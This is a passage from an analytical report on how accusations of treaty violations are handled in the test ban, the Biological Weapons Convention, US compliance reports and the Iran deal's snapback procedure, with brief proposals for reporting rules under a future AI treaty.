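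Osugi thinks that if the treaty had been in force, questions between the two governments would probably have clarified the matter, and that the United States could have asked for an inspection if it still had strong grounds for suspicion. But the accuser would have had to win 30 votes while the secretariat was telling the council that it could not determine the cause. The protocol also limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. A single area could not have covered both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site as well, so the accuser would have had to choose between following the seismic evidence and inspecting the tunnels.

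Article IV sets no deadline for requesting an inspection, but an inspection requested years after a suspected test is much less likely to show whether one took place. Inspectors look for radioactive gases seeping out of the ground. Half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days, and half of any argon-37 in 35. Inspectors in July 2020 might have found these gases, but in February 2026 they would have had to search for a cavity and drill into it, which requires a further vote.

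Osugi also mentions the treaty's voluntary notices of large chemical explosions, which could in some cases prevent suspicions like this one. But the notices cover explosions of 300 tonnes or more, so an ordinary chemical explosion of the size that NORSAR estimated would not have called for one.

### Was it a pretext?

China's foreign ministry called the accusation a fabricated pretext for resuming American nuclear tests. *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Shen Jian, China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, repeated on 23 February that the accusation was "merely a pretext".

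The charge was useful for justifying a return to American nuclear testing. President Trump had announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno recalled this announcement immediately before describing the alleged Chinese tests. According to SWP, the American moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that Yeaw argued in August that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations for explosive testing.

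None of this shows that American officials disbelieved the charge. They had expressed suspicions about Lop Nur six years before Trump's announcement. The delay may also have an innocent explanation. Rodgers and Bermudez note that American scientists ran experiments between 2021 and 2023 to learn what hidden tests look like, and these may have led them to reinterpret the 2020 data. Osugi finds the link between the accusation and any American tests unclear. SWP and Rodgers and Bermudez all argue that the United States would lose from a general return to testing, because it already has data from 1,054 tests, compared with 45 for China by SWP's count. That argument weakens the supposed motive only if the officials who made the charge accept it.

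China's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its site in Nevada. China also declined an invitation to observe the Nevada site under President Biden, and SWP complains that China has offered no convincing alternative explanation of the 2020 signals. A government with something to hide would act this way, but so would an innocent one that guards its nuclear secrets or sees no reason to prove its innocence to a rival.

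### Confidential talks and proposed visits

The two governments later discussed the matter privately. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026) reported that a meeting on nuclear weapons was due on 24 February. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had been "quietly holding talks" with China about its growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). According to *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), the talks took place alongside other meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and the Americans asked China to answer the charge. The treaty encourages governments to ask questions before they accuse, but the United States made its accusation publicly before any of the reported talks,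 and China had committed itself to a flat denial by the time they began.

On 6 October, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, describe the Trump administration as pushing for the visits, but a source quoted in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said China first raised the idea. The officials discussed American national laboratories, their Chinese equivalents and both countries' test sites. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, stressed that the contacts were informal and had produced no agreement, and that Reuters could not confirm CNN's account. An American official said Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

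Rodgers and Bermudez had earlier proposed reciprocal visits that would include the Russian test site. Their advantage over an inspection under the treaty is that each government is both host and guest, so neither has to admit that it is under suspicion. For the same reason, the host would probably choose what to show. Guests might learn what a tunnel is for today, but they would be unlikely to find out what happened in June 2020.

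Better instruments may do more to settle future cases. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test. If it shared the results, the CTBTO and independent seismologists could use them to check future American accusations as well as to detect violations.

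## Accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention: Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no executive council, only a small support unit within the United Nations. A government that suspects a breach can ask the other members to discuss it, or it can complain to the UN Security Council. Members have held two formal consultative meetings, one on a Cuban charge in 1997 and one on a Russian charge in 2022. Russia then took its charge to the Council. Neither case ended with a finding on whether the accused had broken the treaty.

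### Consultation and complaint

Article V commits members to consult and cooperate over any problem with the treaty, but gives few details. According to *Treaties are like roses*, a 2022 CBRNe World article by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, later conferences of the members worked out the procedure. A government can ask another to clarify its conduct, and the other must respond. A government can also call a consultative meeting by writing to the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. These are Britain, Russia and the United States. The United States was accused in both cases, and Russia was the accuser in 2022.

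The formal meeting must open within 60 days of the request. It can seek specialist help but has no experts of its own. Members normally decide by consensus, which lets either the accuser or the accused block a finding.

Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member can take a complaint to the Security Council with whatever evidence it has, and all members must cooperate if the Council opens an investigation. The accuser and the accused can both vote if they are on the Council, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bars them from voting on an inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments are among the five with a veto in the Council.

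### Cuba's charge

On 21 October 1996 a crop-spraying aircraft from a US anti-drug programme crossed Cuba on an authorised flight from Florida to Grand Cayman. Two months later, officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages crops. Cuba alleged that the aircraft had released it. The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below and switched on a smoke generator to mark the aircraft's position. It added that such aircraft could not spray on long flights because their spray tanks carried fuel.

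Rodríguez Parrilla (1997) disputed both points in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*. The pilot had never mentioned the smoke to the air traffic controller, who was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and Cuba had recordings of their radio exchange. Reference books did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment on that model. The main fuel tanks held enough for six and a half hours, and the flight took five and a half.

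These were fair reasons to question the American account, but they were not evidence that the aircraft carried insects. An operator might well want more than an hour's spare fuel for a flight over the sea. The pest had reached other Caribbean islands in the 1980s, so it could have arrived in Cuba without anyone introducing it.

Cuba requested a consultative meeting on 30 June 1997, and members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August under a British ambassador, Ian Soutar. Some governments doubted that the treaty covered insects but agreed to hear Cuba without settling the question. Zanders concludes from the surviving documents that members had only the first day for argument. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions, the United States objected, and members took no action. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar told reporters that the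 flight and the infestation had both happened but that members could not establish that one caused the other.

According to the *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some governments thought that questions remained open, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. They compromised by inviting written observations, including from national experts, for Soutar and six vice-chairs to consider.

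Diplomats therefore assessed the charge from papers that governments had sent them. Zanders counts twelve states that submitted observations. Tamayo, a journalist, counts ten and reports that eight Western states found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam said they could draw no definite conclusion. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all members that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He blamed the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

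Better evidence might have been available. Zanders points out that neither government asked for an independent genetic analysis comparing the insects with others from the region. A close match with insects from a neighbouring island would have made natural spread more likely, though it could not have ruled out a deliberate release. Cuba also never challenged the United States to show that the aircraft's spraying equipment could not release insects or their eggs.

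Cuba did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed an investigation. Zanders considers the consultation a success at managing the conflict because the two governments more or less agreed to disagree. But it left Cuba's charge unproven and did not clear the United States.

### Russia's charge

Russia had complained for years about American-funded laboratories in former Soviet countries. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it accused Ukraine and the United States of conducting military biological work there, and it raised the charge in the Security Council three times by mid-May. The third time, its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, also used the charge to justify the war, saying that only Russia's "special military operation" could prevent this dangerous activity.

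UN disarmament officials told the Council each time that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Russia objected that the officials were relying on American and Ukrainian declarations they could not verify. This was a reasonable objection to treating the UN statements as proof that there was no programme, but it was not evidence for Russia's accusation.

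Russia then requested a consultative meeting, which opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. The Russian Foreign Ministry's working paper *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) began with a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry, which it called the legal basis for the projects. Another Foreign Ministry paper, *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022), argued that judging the research required knowing which health problems Ukraine had, presumably to suggest that work on diseases rare in Ukraine needed some other explanation.

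Work on dangerous germs is weak evidence of a violation because the treaty allows it for peaceful purposes. Military funding may justify a question, but the United States had long paid for projects in the region to keep Soviet-era scientists and materials from contributing to the spread of weapons. Zanders found that many of the documents Russia called secret had been public for years, some on the US embassy's website. Russia also treated the destruction of germs in Ukrainian laboratories after the invasion as a cover-up, but the scientists were following World Health Organization advice meant to prevent a major accident.

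The United States and Ukraine responded on 5 and 6 September, in statements and working papers. Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, described the projects as peaceful cooperation and said the American delegation had dispelled the allegations. China later said some of Russia's questions had gone unanswered. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), the meeting was private and nobody prepared summary records, although governments could publish their own papers.

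The other members again had to judge the charge themselves. None of the 89 states taking part joined Russia in formally accusing the United States and Ukraine. Eight gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many backed the two accused countries, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*.

The final report mentions none of this. It records that members reached no consensus on the outcome, and it welcomes the parties' efforts to clarify their positions in almost the same words as the 1997 report. Someone who read only the two reports could not tell that Russia's charge had met such wide opposition.

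### The Security Council vote

On 24 October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint under Article VI, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) notes that Russia enclosed a draft resolution for a commission to investigate its allegations and report by 30 November. The commission would have consisted of all 15 Council members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine.

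In the Council's vote on 2 November, Russia and China supported the resolution, the United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the other ten members abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*, 2022). The resolution needed nine votes in favour and received two, so it would have failed even if its three opponents had no veto.

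Several states that abstained criticized Russia's evidence. Ireland said that Russia had presented no credible evidence. Norway reviewed the documents attached to the complaint and found mainly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. It also objected that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence that Article VI requires, and that no commission could complete its work in 28 days.

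Other states were more concerned about the convention's lack of agreed procedures for handling complaints and verifying compliance. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on when and how to use Article VI before the Council set a precedent. India and Brazil called for a binding agreement on verification. Ghana wanted a strong initial case before any formal investigation, but said that only further assessment by relevant institutions could settle what Ukraine's programmes were for.

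### A weak charge, or an untested one?

On one reading, the procedure worked. Russia had to put its questions to the accused in front of 89 states, and the accused had to answer. Russia then asked the Council for an investigation, but only China supported the request. Governments with no stake in defending American laboratories had studied Russia's documents and found too little evidence to justify going further. On this view, the procedure worked like a preliminary hearing in a criminal case, which stops charges that lack the evidence for a trial.

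The other reading is that nobody had tested the charge. No independent expert visited the laboratories or examined their records on behalf of the members. Most governments had alliances or trade to consider when they spoke, so a count of their opinions is weak evidence of what happened in a laboratory. Russia was still able to say after the vote that it had outstanding questions.

The first reading is right about the accusation. Russia was the party asking for an investigation, and after six months of raising the matter it had offered mostly public documents and inferences from them. The second reading is right that the outcome could not clear the United States and Ukraine. If Russia had made an honest charge on thin evidence, the Council would have had no good way to obtain more. The lack of a technical body also harmed the two accused countries, because they had no independent report to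 cite when Russia repeated its allegations.

A technical body would probably not have satisfied Russia, which had rejected the OPCW's findings on chemical attacks in Syria. In 2018 Russia had also declined an invitation to join a visit to a Georgian laboratory it had accused of weapons work, saying that such visits had no formal status under the convention. An independent report could still have helped governments such as Ghana's, which wanted a better basis for judgement than the parties' competing statements. Inspectors would have had difficulty getting access during the war, especially to any sites under Russian occupation, where they would have needed permission from both Kyiv and the Russian forces.

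### The filters in the 2001 draft protocol

Soutar's letter on the Cuban case had urged governments to finish negotiating a protocol that would have given the convention an organisation with inspectors. The chair of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a complete draft in spring 2001. Under this draft, an investigation of a suspected attack would go ahead unless the organisation's executive council voted to stop it, while an investigation of a suspected laboratory or factory would need the approval of a majority of council members present and voting.

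The difference makes sense because traces of an attack soon disappear, and the accuser is often the victim and can invite inspectors onto its own soil. Inspecting a laboratory exposes the secrets of the accused, so the risk of abuse is greater. The draft also excluded natural outbreaks of disease, and a government that based its accusation on an outbreak would have had to explain why it thought the cause was not natural.

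Cuba's request would probably have faced the easier test. Inspectors could have collected insects in Matanzas within weeks of the discovery, although they would have needed American cooperation to examine the aircraft. Russia's accusation concerned laboratories, so its request would have needed a majority in favour. Abstentions would not have counted, whereas under the test ban they help the accused. If the organisation's council had split as the Security Council did, the request would have failed by three votes to two. If two of the ten abstainers had voted in favour, it would have passed by four to three, and four governments out of 15 could have started an inspection under a rule meant to protect the accused.

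The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued in March that the United States would have to choose between leading the effort and bearing responsibility for its failure. In July the United States rejected Tóth's draft, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and the members have never tried these filters.

### The working group in 2026

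Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, a few weeks after the Council vote, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block its report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the direction of the talks had broad support and that objections came mainly from Iran and Russia. The United States has questioned language on legally binding verification.

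By the end of August, members had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They can withdraw their agreement to any part until they adopt the whole text. The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December, and the group reports to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

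Agreement on the draft would not bring inspectors soon. The draft provides for a further working group on verification, and in August members were still negotiating what that group should discuss. Russia also wants members to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad. These declarations could provide some of the information Russia demanded in 2022 without anyone having to make an accusation, though they would again come from the governments concerned.

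Some delegates have begun to wonder whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be a better basis for new measures. The UN Secretary-General can already investigate alleged use under a mechanism linked to that treaty. But the mechanism does not cover laboratory research, so an accusation like Russia's would still have to go through Articles V and VI of the Biological Weapons Convention.

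## National compliance reports as accusations

Cuba and Russia each took their accusations to the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, and neither obtained a finding. A government can instead publish its own findings. The United States has done so since January 1984, when the Reagan administration sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of arms control agreements. The State Department now issues a compliance report almost every year. The United States doesn't need other countries' approval to publish these reports, but this means that one government chooses the cases, weighs the evidence and judges everyone's conduct, including its own.

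### The charges of 1984

*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a history by a senior State Department official, quotes the Reagan administration's main charge, that the Soviet Union kept an offensive biological weapons programme and took part in the "production, transfer and use of toxins". In his message to Congress, President Reagan was less certain about some other charges, saying that the radar near Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and that the Soviet Union was "likely" to have exceeded a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests.

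Later evidence supported two of these charges and weakened the other two. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the radar violation in 1989, and President Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the biological programme had existed. The testing charge was probably wrong. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. American analysts had overestimated their size because the rock under the main Soviet site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. The toxin charge rested largely on reports of "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues identified samples as bee droppings.

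The testing charge was weak, so the word "likely" suited it. But the administration stated the toxin charge without any such qualifier, in the same sentence as the true charge about the biological programme.

The Soviet Union replied within days with a list of American violations. It complained, for example, about shelters that hid missile silos from satellites and about new American radars.

### Who writes the report

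In 1985 Congress required an annual report on Soviet compliance, and in the 1990s it replaced that law with a broader one. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the president to report by 15 April each year on the compliance of the United States and other states. The secretary of state prepares the report in consultation with the defence and energy secretaries and the country's most senior military officer, and the head of the intelligence agencies must concur. For each disputed agreement, the report must describe the problem and the efforts to resolve it, and assess the damage to American security. The officials who make these judgements must also recommend a response.

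Congress's rules for the compliance report do much more to stop a president from overlooking violations than from exaggerating them. Significant questions about another country's compliance must stay in the report until the government resolves them. If the president misses the April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. Congress added that rule in 2015, after a gap in publication between 2005 and 2010. Another law, published on govinfo, requires the defence secretary to tell the president about any significant case that the report omits or describes very differently. The president must then have several agencies review the case.

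### What the grades mean

The newest public edition appears to be the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. It defines a "violation" as an act or omission that the United States has determined is contrary to a state's obligations under an international agreement. A "compliance concern" means that the government has reason to believe a state may have broken an obligation but has not reached a determination because the facts or the law are uncertain. For political commitments that are not legally binding, the department uses the term "adherence" instead of "compliance."

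The department's findings vary by country. It found that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It wrote that it "does not have sufficient information to determine" whether China had eliminated its past biological warfare programme. It found that the evidence "does not support a conclusion" that Burma violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but it remained concerned about secrecy over Burma's past nuclear work.

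The term "concern" does not distinguish a nearly proven breach from a faint suspicion, or doubt about what happened from doubt about what the treaty means. The scale also has no clear grade for a state that has answered a charge well. The department had no new concerns about Burma but still referred readers to the details it had published in 2011 and 2012.

The department also says that it makes no findings solely about possible future breaches. Its finding on Iran stretches that rule. The department states that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024, then adds that Iran had become better placed to do so and that building one would violate the treaty. All of this may be true, but a hurried reader could mistake the warning about the future for part of a charge about 2024.

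### How the wording on Russia's biological programme changed

The judgement on Soviet and Russian biological weapons has run through the reports from the start. Ford quotes the first four of these editions:

| Edition | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1984 | The Soviet Union has an offensive programme and has repeatedly violated the convention |
| 2005 | Russia "continues to maintain an offensive BW program in violation of the Convention" |
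| 2010 | There are "no indications" that Russian research had a banned purpose, but it "remains unclear" whether Russia has dealt with what it inherited |
| 2020 | The available information "does not allow the United States to conclude" that Russia has destroyed or converted its past programme |
| 2025 | Russia has an offensive programme and is in violation |

Ford argues that the reports reflect changes in Moscow's behaviour, which was worse when relations with Washington were hostile. But the same pattern would appear if Moscow's behaviour had stayed the same and American officials had written more harshly about Russia when relations were bad. The 2010 edition came out in the year the two countries signed the New START nuclear treaty, when the Obama administration was trying to improve relations.

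What Russia did with the Soviet programme is a useful test because much of the answer lies in the past. The U.S. Department of State now says that Russia absorbed the programme without dismantling it, and that it "has continued and evolved". If so, the 2010 edition was too mild. The change could be due to new intelligence or a different reading of old intelligence. Readers of the public text cannot tell which, because the department may put some of its findings and evidence in secret annexes.

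### From concern to accusation over Chinese testing

The wording on Chinese nuclear tests changed much faster. Liang reports that in August 2019 the State Department judged that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but the department did not find a violation. The phrase "tests or experiments" could include permitted work that produces no nuclear chain reaction.

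The next edition listed reasons for concern about China's test site at Lop Nur. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) quotes them: possible preparations to operate the site all year, chambers for containing explosions, extensive digging, and frequent blocking of data from monitoring stations in China. Outsiders could check the claim about blocked data. In April 2020 a spokeswoman for the test-ban organisation said that an interruption had begun in 2018 but that data had flowed continuously since the end of August 2019. The complaint had a basis, but the problem seemed to have stopped.

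The April 2025 edition reported no new issue and repeated that the United States "remains concerned". Ten months later DiNanno, the under secretary of state, accused China outright in his Geneva speech. The department defines a concern as a case in which it has reached no determination, so officials either reached one during those ten months or had kept an earlier one secret. DiNanno did not say which in the speech. In October, Daryl Kimball noted in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the charge.

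China answered with counter-accusations. Its ambassador, Shen Jian, called the United States "the culprit for the aggravation of the arms race", according to TWZ. That charge is irrelevant to what happened at Lop Nur, though it may be a fair complaint about American policy. In April 2020 the Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed the earlier concerns as groundless and not worth refuting. Chinese officials have also demanded answers about American biological laboratories, including the army's research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

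### The charges over the INF Treaty

The United States and Russia each accused the other of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government could send inspectors to check.

According to Ford, the compliance reports of 2010 to 2013 said that "no issues" had been raised under the treaty in the preceding period. The United States later dated the first flight tests of a banned Russian cruise missile to 2008. The reports may still have been literally correct, because each edition covers the year before and American diplomats first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013. But a reader would have taken the wording to mean that there were no compliance problems.

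In July 2014 the State Department declared Russia in violation of the INF Treaty. It did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, which made it easier for Russia to complain that the charge was too vague to answer. In November 2018 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the reasoning in public. He said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, a kind of test the treaty allowed for some missiles not meant for use on land. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile ground launcher to less than 500 km. Coats argued that Russia had split the tests to hide a ground-launched missile with a banned range.

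Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 km. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister and launcher. The United States did not attend, reasonably objecting that the canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

Russia also made three charges of its own:

| Russian charge | American answer |
|---|---|
| The United States used banned missiles as targets in missile-defence tests | The treaty permitted such targets |
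| American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | Drones return to base, so they are not missiles |
| Launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The launchers lacked the equipment and software to do so |

The charge about Romania was the most serious, because American warships fire Tomahawks from the same family of launchers as those at the Romanian site. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from one of these launchers on land. The Pentagon said that the system it tested was not the one used in Romania. The test suggests that Russia's worry had some basis, though it does not prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty.

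The American charge was still the stronger one. The United States alleged that missile flights had taken place, whereas the Russian charges were mostly about definitions and what equipment might do. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018. Their support is weak corroboration where it relied on American intelligence, but the Dutch government said its own information confirmed the violation. The charge also came from the Obama administration, which wanted further nuclear agreements with Russia and had little reason to invent an obstacle. The administration did publish the finding a few months after Russia seized Crimea, when it had less to lose by accusing Moscow. But it had privately raised concerns about the missile almost a year before the seizure, so Crimea cannot explain why it suspected a breach.

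None of this settled the matter between the United States and Russia, which by then routinely exchanged lists of charges. In August 2010, shortly after that year's American report, the Russian Foreign Ministry had published its own list of alleged American violations of several treaties.

### The dispute of 2019

In April 2019 Reuters reported that the new compliance report had caused a quarrel inside the American government. Its unnamed sources said intelligence officials and some State Department officials feared the report politicised and slanted assessments of Iran. The Trump administration had left the Iran nuclear deal a year earlier and was building a case against the country.

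The unnamed sources may have had their own motives, and the public could not see the disputed intelligence. But the quarrel exposed a weakness in the legal requirement for the intelligence chief to concur. The requirement gives the agencies a way to resist a bad finding, yet the published text does not have to record who disagreed or why. American intelligence estimates often record dissent. The 2002 estimate on Iraq included objections from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which correctly doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

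Critics have accused both Democratic and Republican administrations of bias in the State Department's compliance report. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* argued that the 2012 edition reflected the Obama administration's policy preferences and was too soft on Russia. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence while the Trump administration was itself abandoning arms control agreements. Both complaints could be right, since the Obama administration may have understated its case and the Trump administration may have overstated its own.

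The timing of an accusation can also be political. The Washington Times (2020) reported that in June 2020, on the eve of talks with Moscow, the American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, described nine Russian failures from the forthcoming report. Ford's paper, published the same week, also used the record to argue for tougher verification in the next agreement. The failures may all have been real, but publicizing them that week was obviously useful to the United States.

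### What the reports are worth

Regular publication makes it easier to hold a government to what it has said. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) compared that year's edition with the previous one and identified the major additions. In *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, Loftis (2020) found charges in the 2020 summary that had been absent in 2019. Such comparisons would be much harder if the accusations were scattered through speeches. A written record can also help secure a remedy. Ford credits sustained American pressure, repeated in the reports, with persuading the Soviet Union to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar.

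An accused state has no right to reply in the report that accuses it, though the State Department sometimes includes that state's side. The 2025 chapter on Iran, for example, quotes Iranian denials about two suspected nuclear sites. But the chapter on Russia's biological programme contains no Russian answer to the central charge, and the department acknowledges that it held no discussions with Russia on the subject in 2024.

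The department is much gentler with the United States, which it found in compliance with all its obligations. It wrote that when other countries had formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the government had reviewed the matter "to confirm" that it had complied. That wording suggests the government assumed the answer before the review. The law also requires a compilation of the substantive questions raised about American conduct during the year. The public chapter on American compliance lists none, although it discloses steps the United States had taken against Russia under New START, such as withholding data and refusing inspections, and calls them lawful countermeasures.

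### Rules a treaty could set

An AI agreement could not stop its members from publishing reports like these, and doing so would deprive it of useful information. But it could set conditions for reports that a government wanted the treaty organisation to circulate or act on. Requiring common grading terms would be a good start, provided the terms separated doubts about facts from doubts about law. For example, an accuser might think it "likely" that a training run exceeded the treaty's limit if repeated calculations count towards that limit, but "uncertain" whether the treaty counts them. A single grade of "concern" would not show which question the other government needed to answer.

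The organisation should publish the accused's answer beside the charge. It could allow a month for a reply and then publish the charge with either the reply or a note that the accused refused to answer, so that the accused could not delay publication indefinitely by staying silent. If the accused submitted its own records of the training run, readers could compare them with the accuser's estimate. Urgent suspicions would need a faster process, since a month is long enough to finish a training run or delete the records.

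Governments should also have to explain every change of grade. They could simply state whether it came from new evidence, a fresh analysis of old evidence, or a different reading of the rule. The need to protect secret sources would limit the detail, but even knowing which of these reasons applied would have helped readers judge the changing findings on Russia's biological programme. Governments should also give a reason when they lower a grade or drop a charge, and publish the correction as prominently as the original accusation.

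Each report should list the accusations other members have made against the government that wrote it, along with that government's answers. A fixed publication date would make it harder to time accusations to coincide with a summit, though a government could still announce them early in a speech, as Billingslea did.

These conditions must not become so demanding that only great powers can meet them. The American report draws on intelligence agencies and several departments, resources that a small state with one worrying satellite image does not have. Such a state should be able to file a single page at the lowest grade, attach the image, and ask for an explanation.

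## The Iran nuclear deal's dispute procedure and the snapbacks of 2020 and 2025

A national compliance report does not bind other governments, but under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, one government's accusation could bring back UN sanctions within 30 days, even if every other member of the Security Council objected. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Its parties were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The United States tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, but almost all the other Council members treated the attempt as invalid. France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, tried again in 2025. Iran was well over the deal's limits both times, but governments argued mostly about who could make the accusation and how.

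### From a complaint to the Security Council

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, set out the procedure. A party that believed another was breaking its commitments could refer the matter to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat. The commission had 15 days to resolve it. Any party could then take the matter to the foreign ministers, who also had 15 days.

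The complainant or the accused could also ask for a three-member advisory board, which would work alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side appointed one member, and the third was independent. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the commission then had up to 5 days to consider it. The commission and the ministers could extend their deadlines only by consensus, so the accused could not stall the case alone. Without extensions, these steps and the commission's initial review took at most 35 days in total.

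If the complainant was still not satisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. The notice had to describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps.

The advisory board was the deal's closest equivalent to an independent technical panel, but it was optional and the complainant could ignore its opinion. The complainant also decided whether the answer to its complaint was good enough and how serious the breach was. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) suggested that the deal's reference to good faith would help to limit abuse, but the deal did not appoint anyone to judge whether a complainant had acted in good faith.

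### How the veto came to help the accuser

The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran in resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010. Resolution 2231 lifted them, and its paragraphs 11 and 12 set out how they could return. Within 30 days of a notice, the Council had to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt the draft, the old sanctions came back automatically at the end of the thirtieth day, which is known as snapback.

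Any permanent member could veto the draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so Britain could accuse Iran and then restore the sanctions with its own veto, even if the other 14 members voted for the draft. Iran could in theory send a notice too, but that would have restored the sanctions on Iran itself. Its only practical remedy against the other parties was to stop keeping its own commitments.

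Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that the governments negotiating with Iran worried a permanent member of the Security Council would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Snapback let them restore the old sanctions without anyone being able to block it, which made lifting them less risky. It also committed them to a response in advance, as inspection-game models recommend. In those models, however, an instrument reading triggers the response, while paragraph 11 required only a statement of what the accuser "believes".

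Under snapback, an accuser did not have to persuade anyone. To get ordinary sanctions, an accuser on the Council has to win over at least eight other members and avoid a veto. Resolution 2231 did not replace that test with another, such as a minimum standard of evidence or a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were monitoring the deal. The Council said only that it intended to take into account the views of the states involved and any opinion from the advisory board.

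The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires those who want to stop an accuser to win a vote, but there an accusation leads only to an inspection. Under Resolution 2231, it led to a penalty, and the accuser could vote. In the illustrative model of an accuser's choice, a permanent member would have had a q of 1, so it could be certain of success however weak its evidence.

The resolution softened the effects slightly. The accuser could stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue was resolved, and restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed. The Council also declared that the deal's provisions should not set a precedent for any other state.

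### The American attempt in 2020

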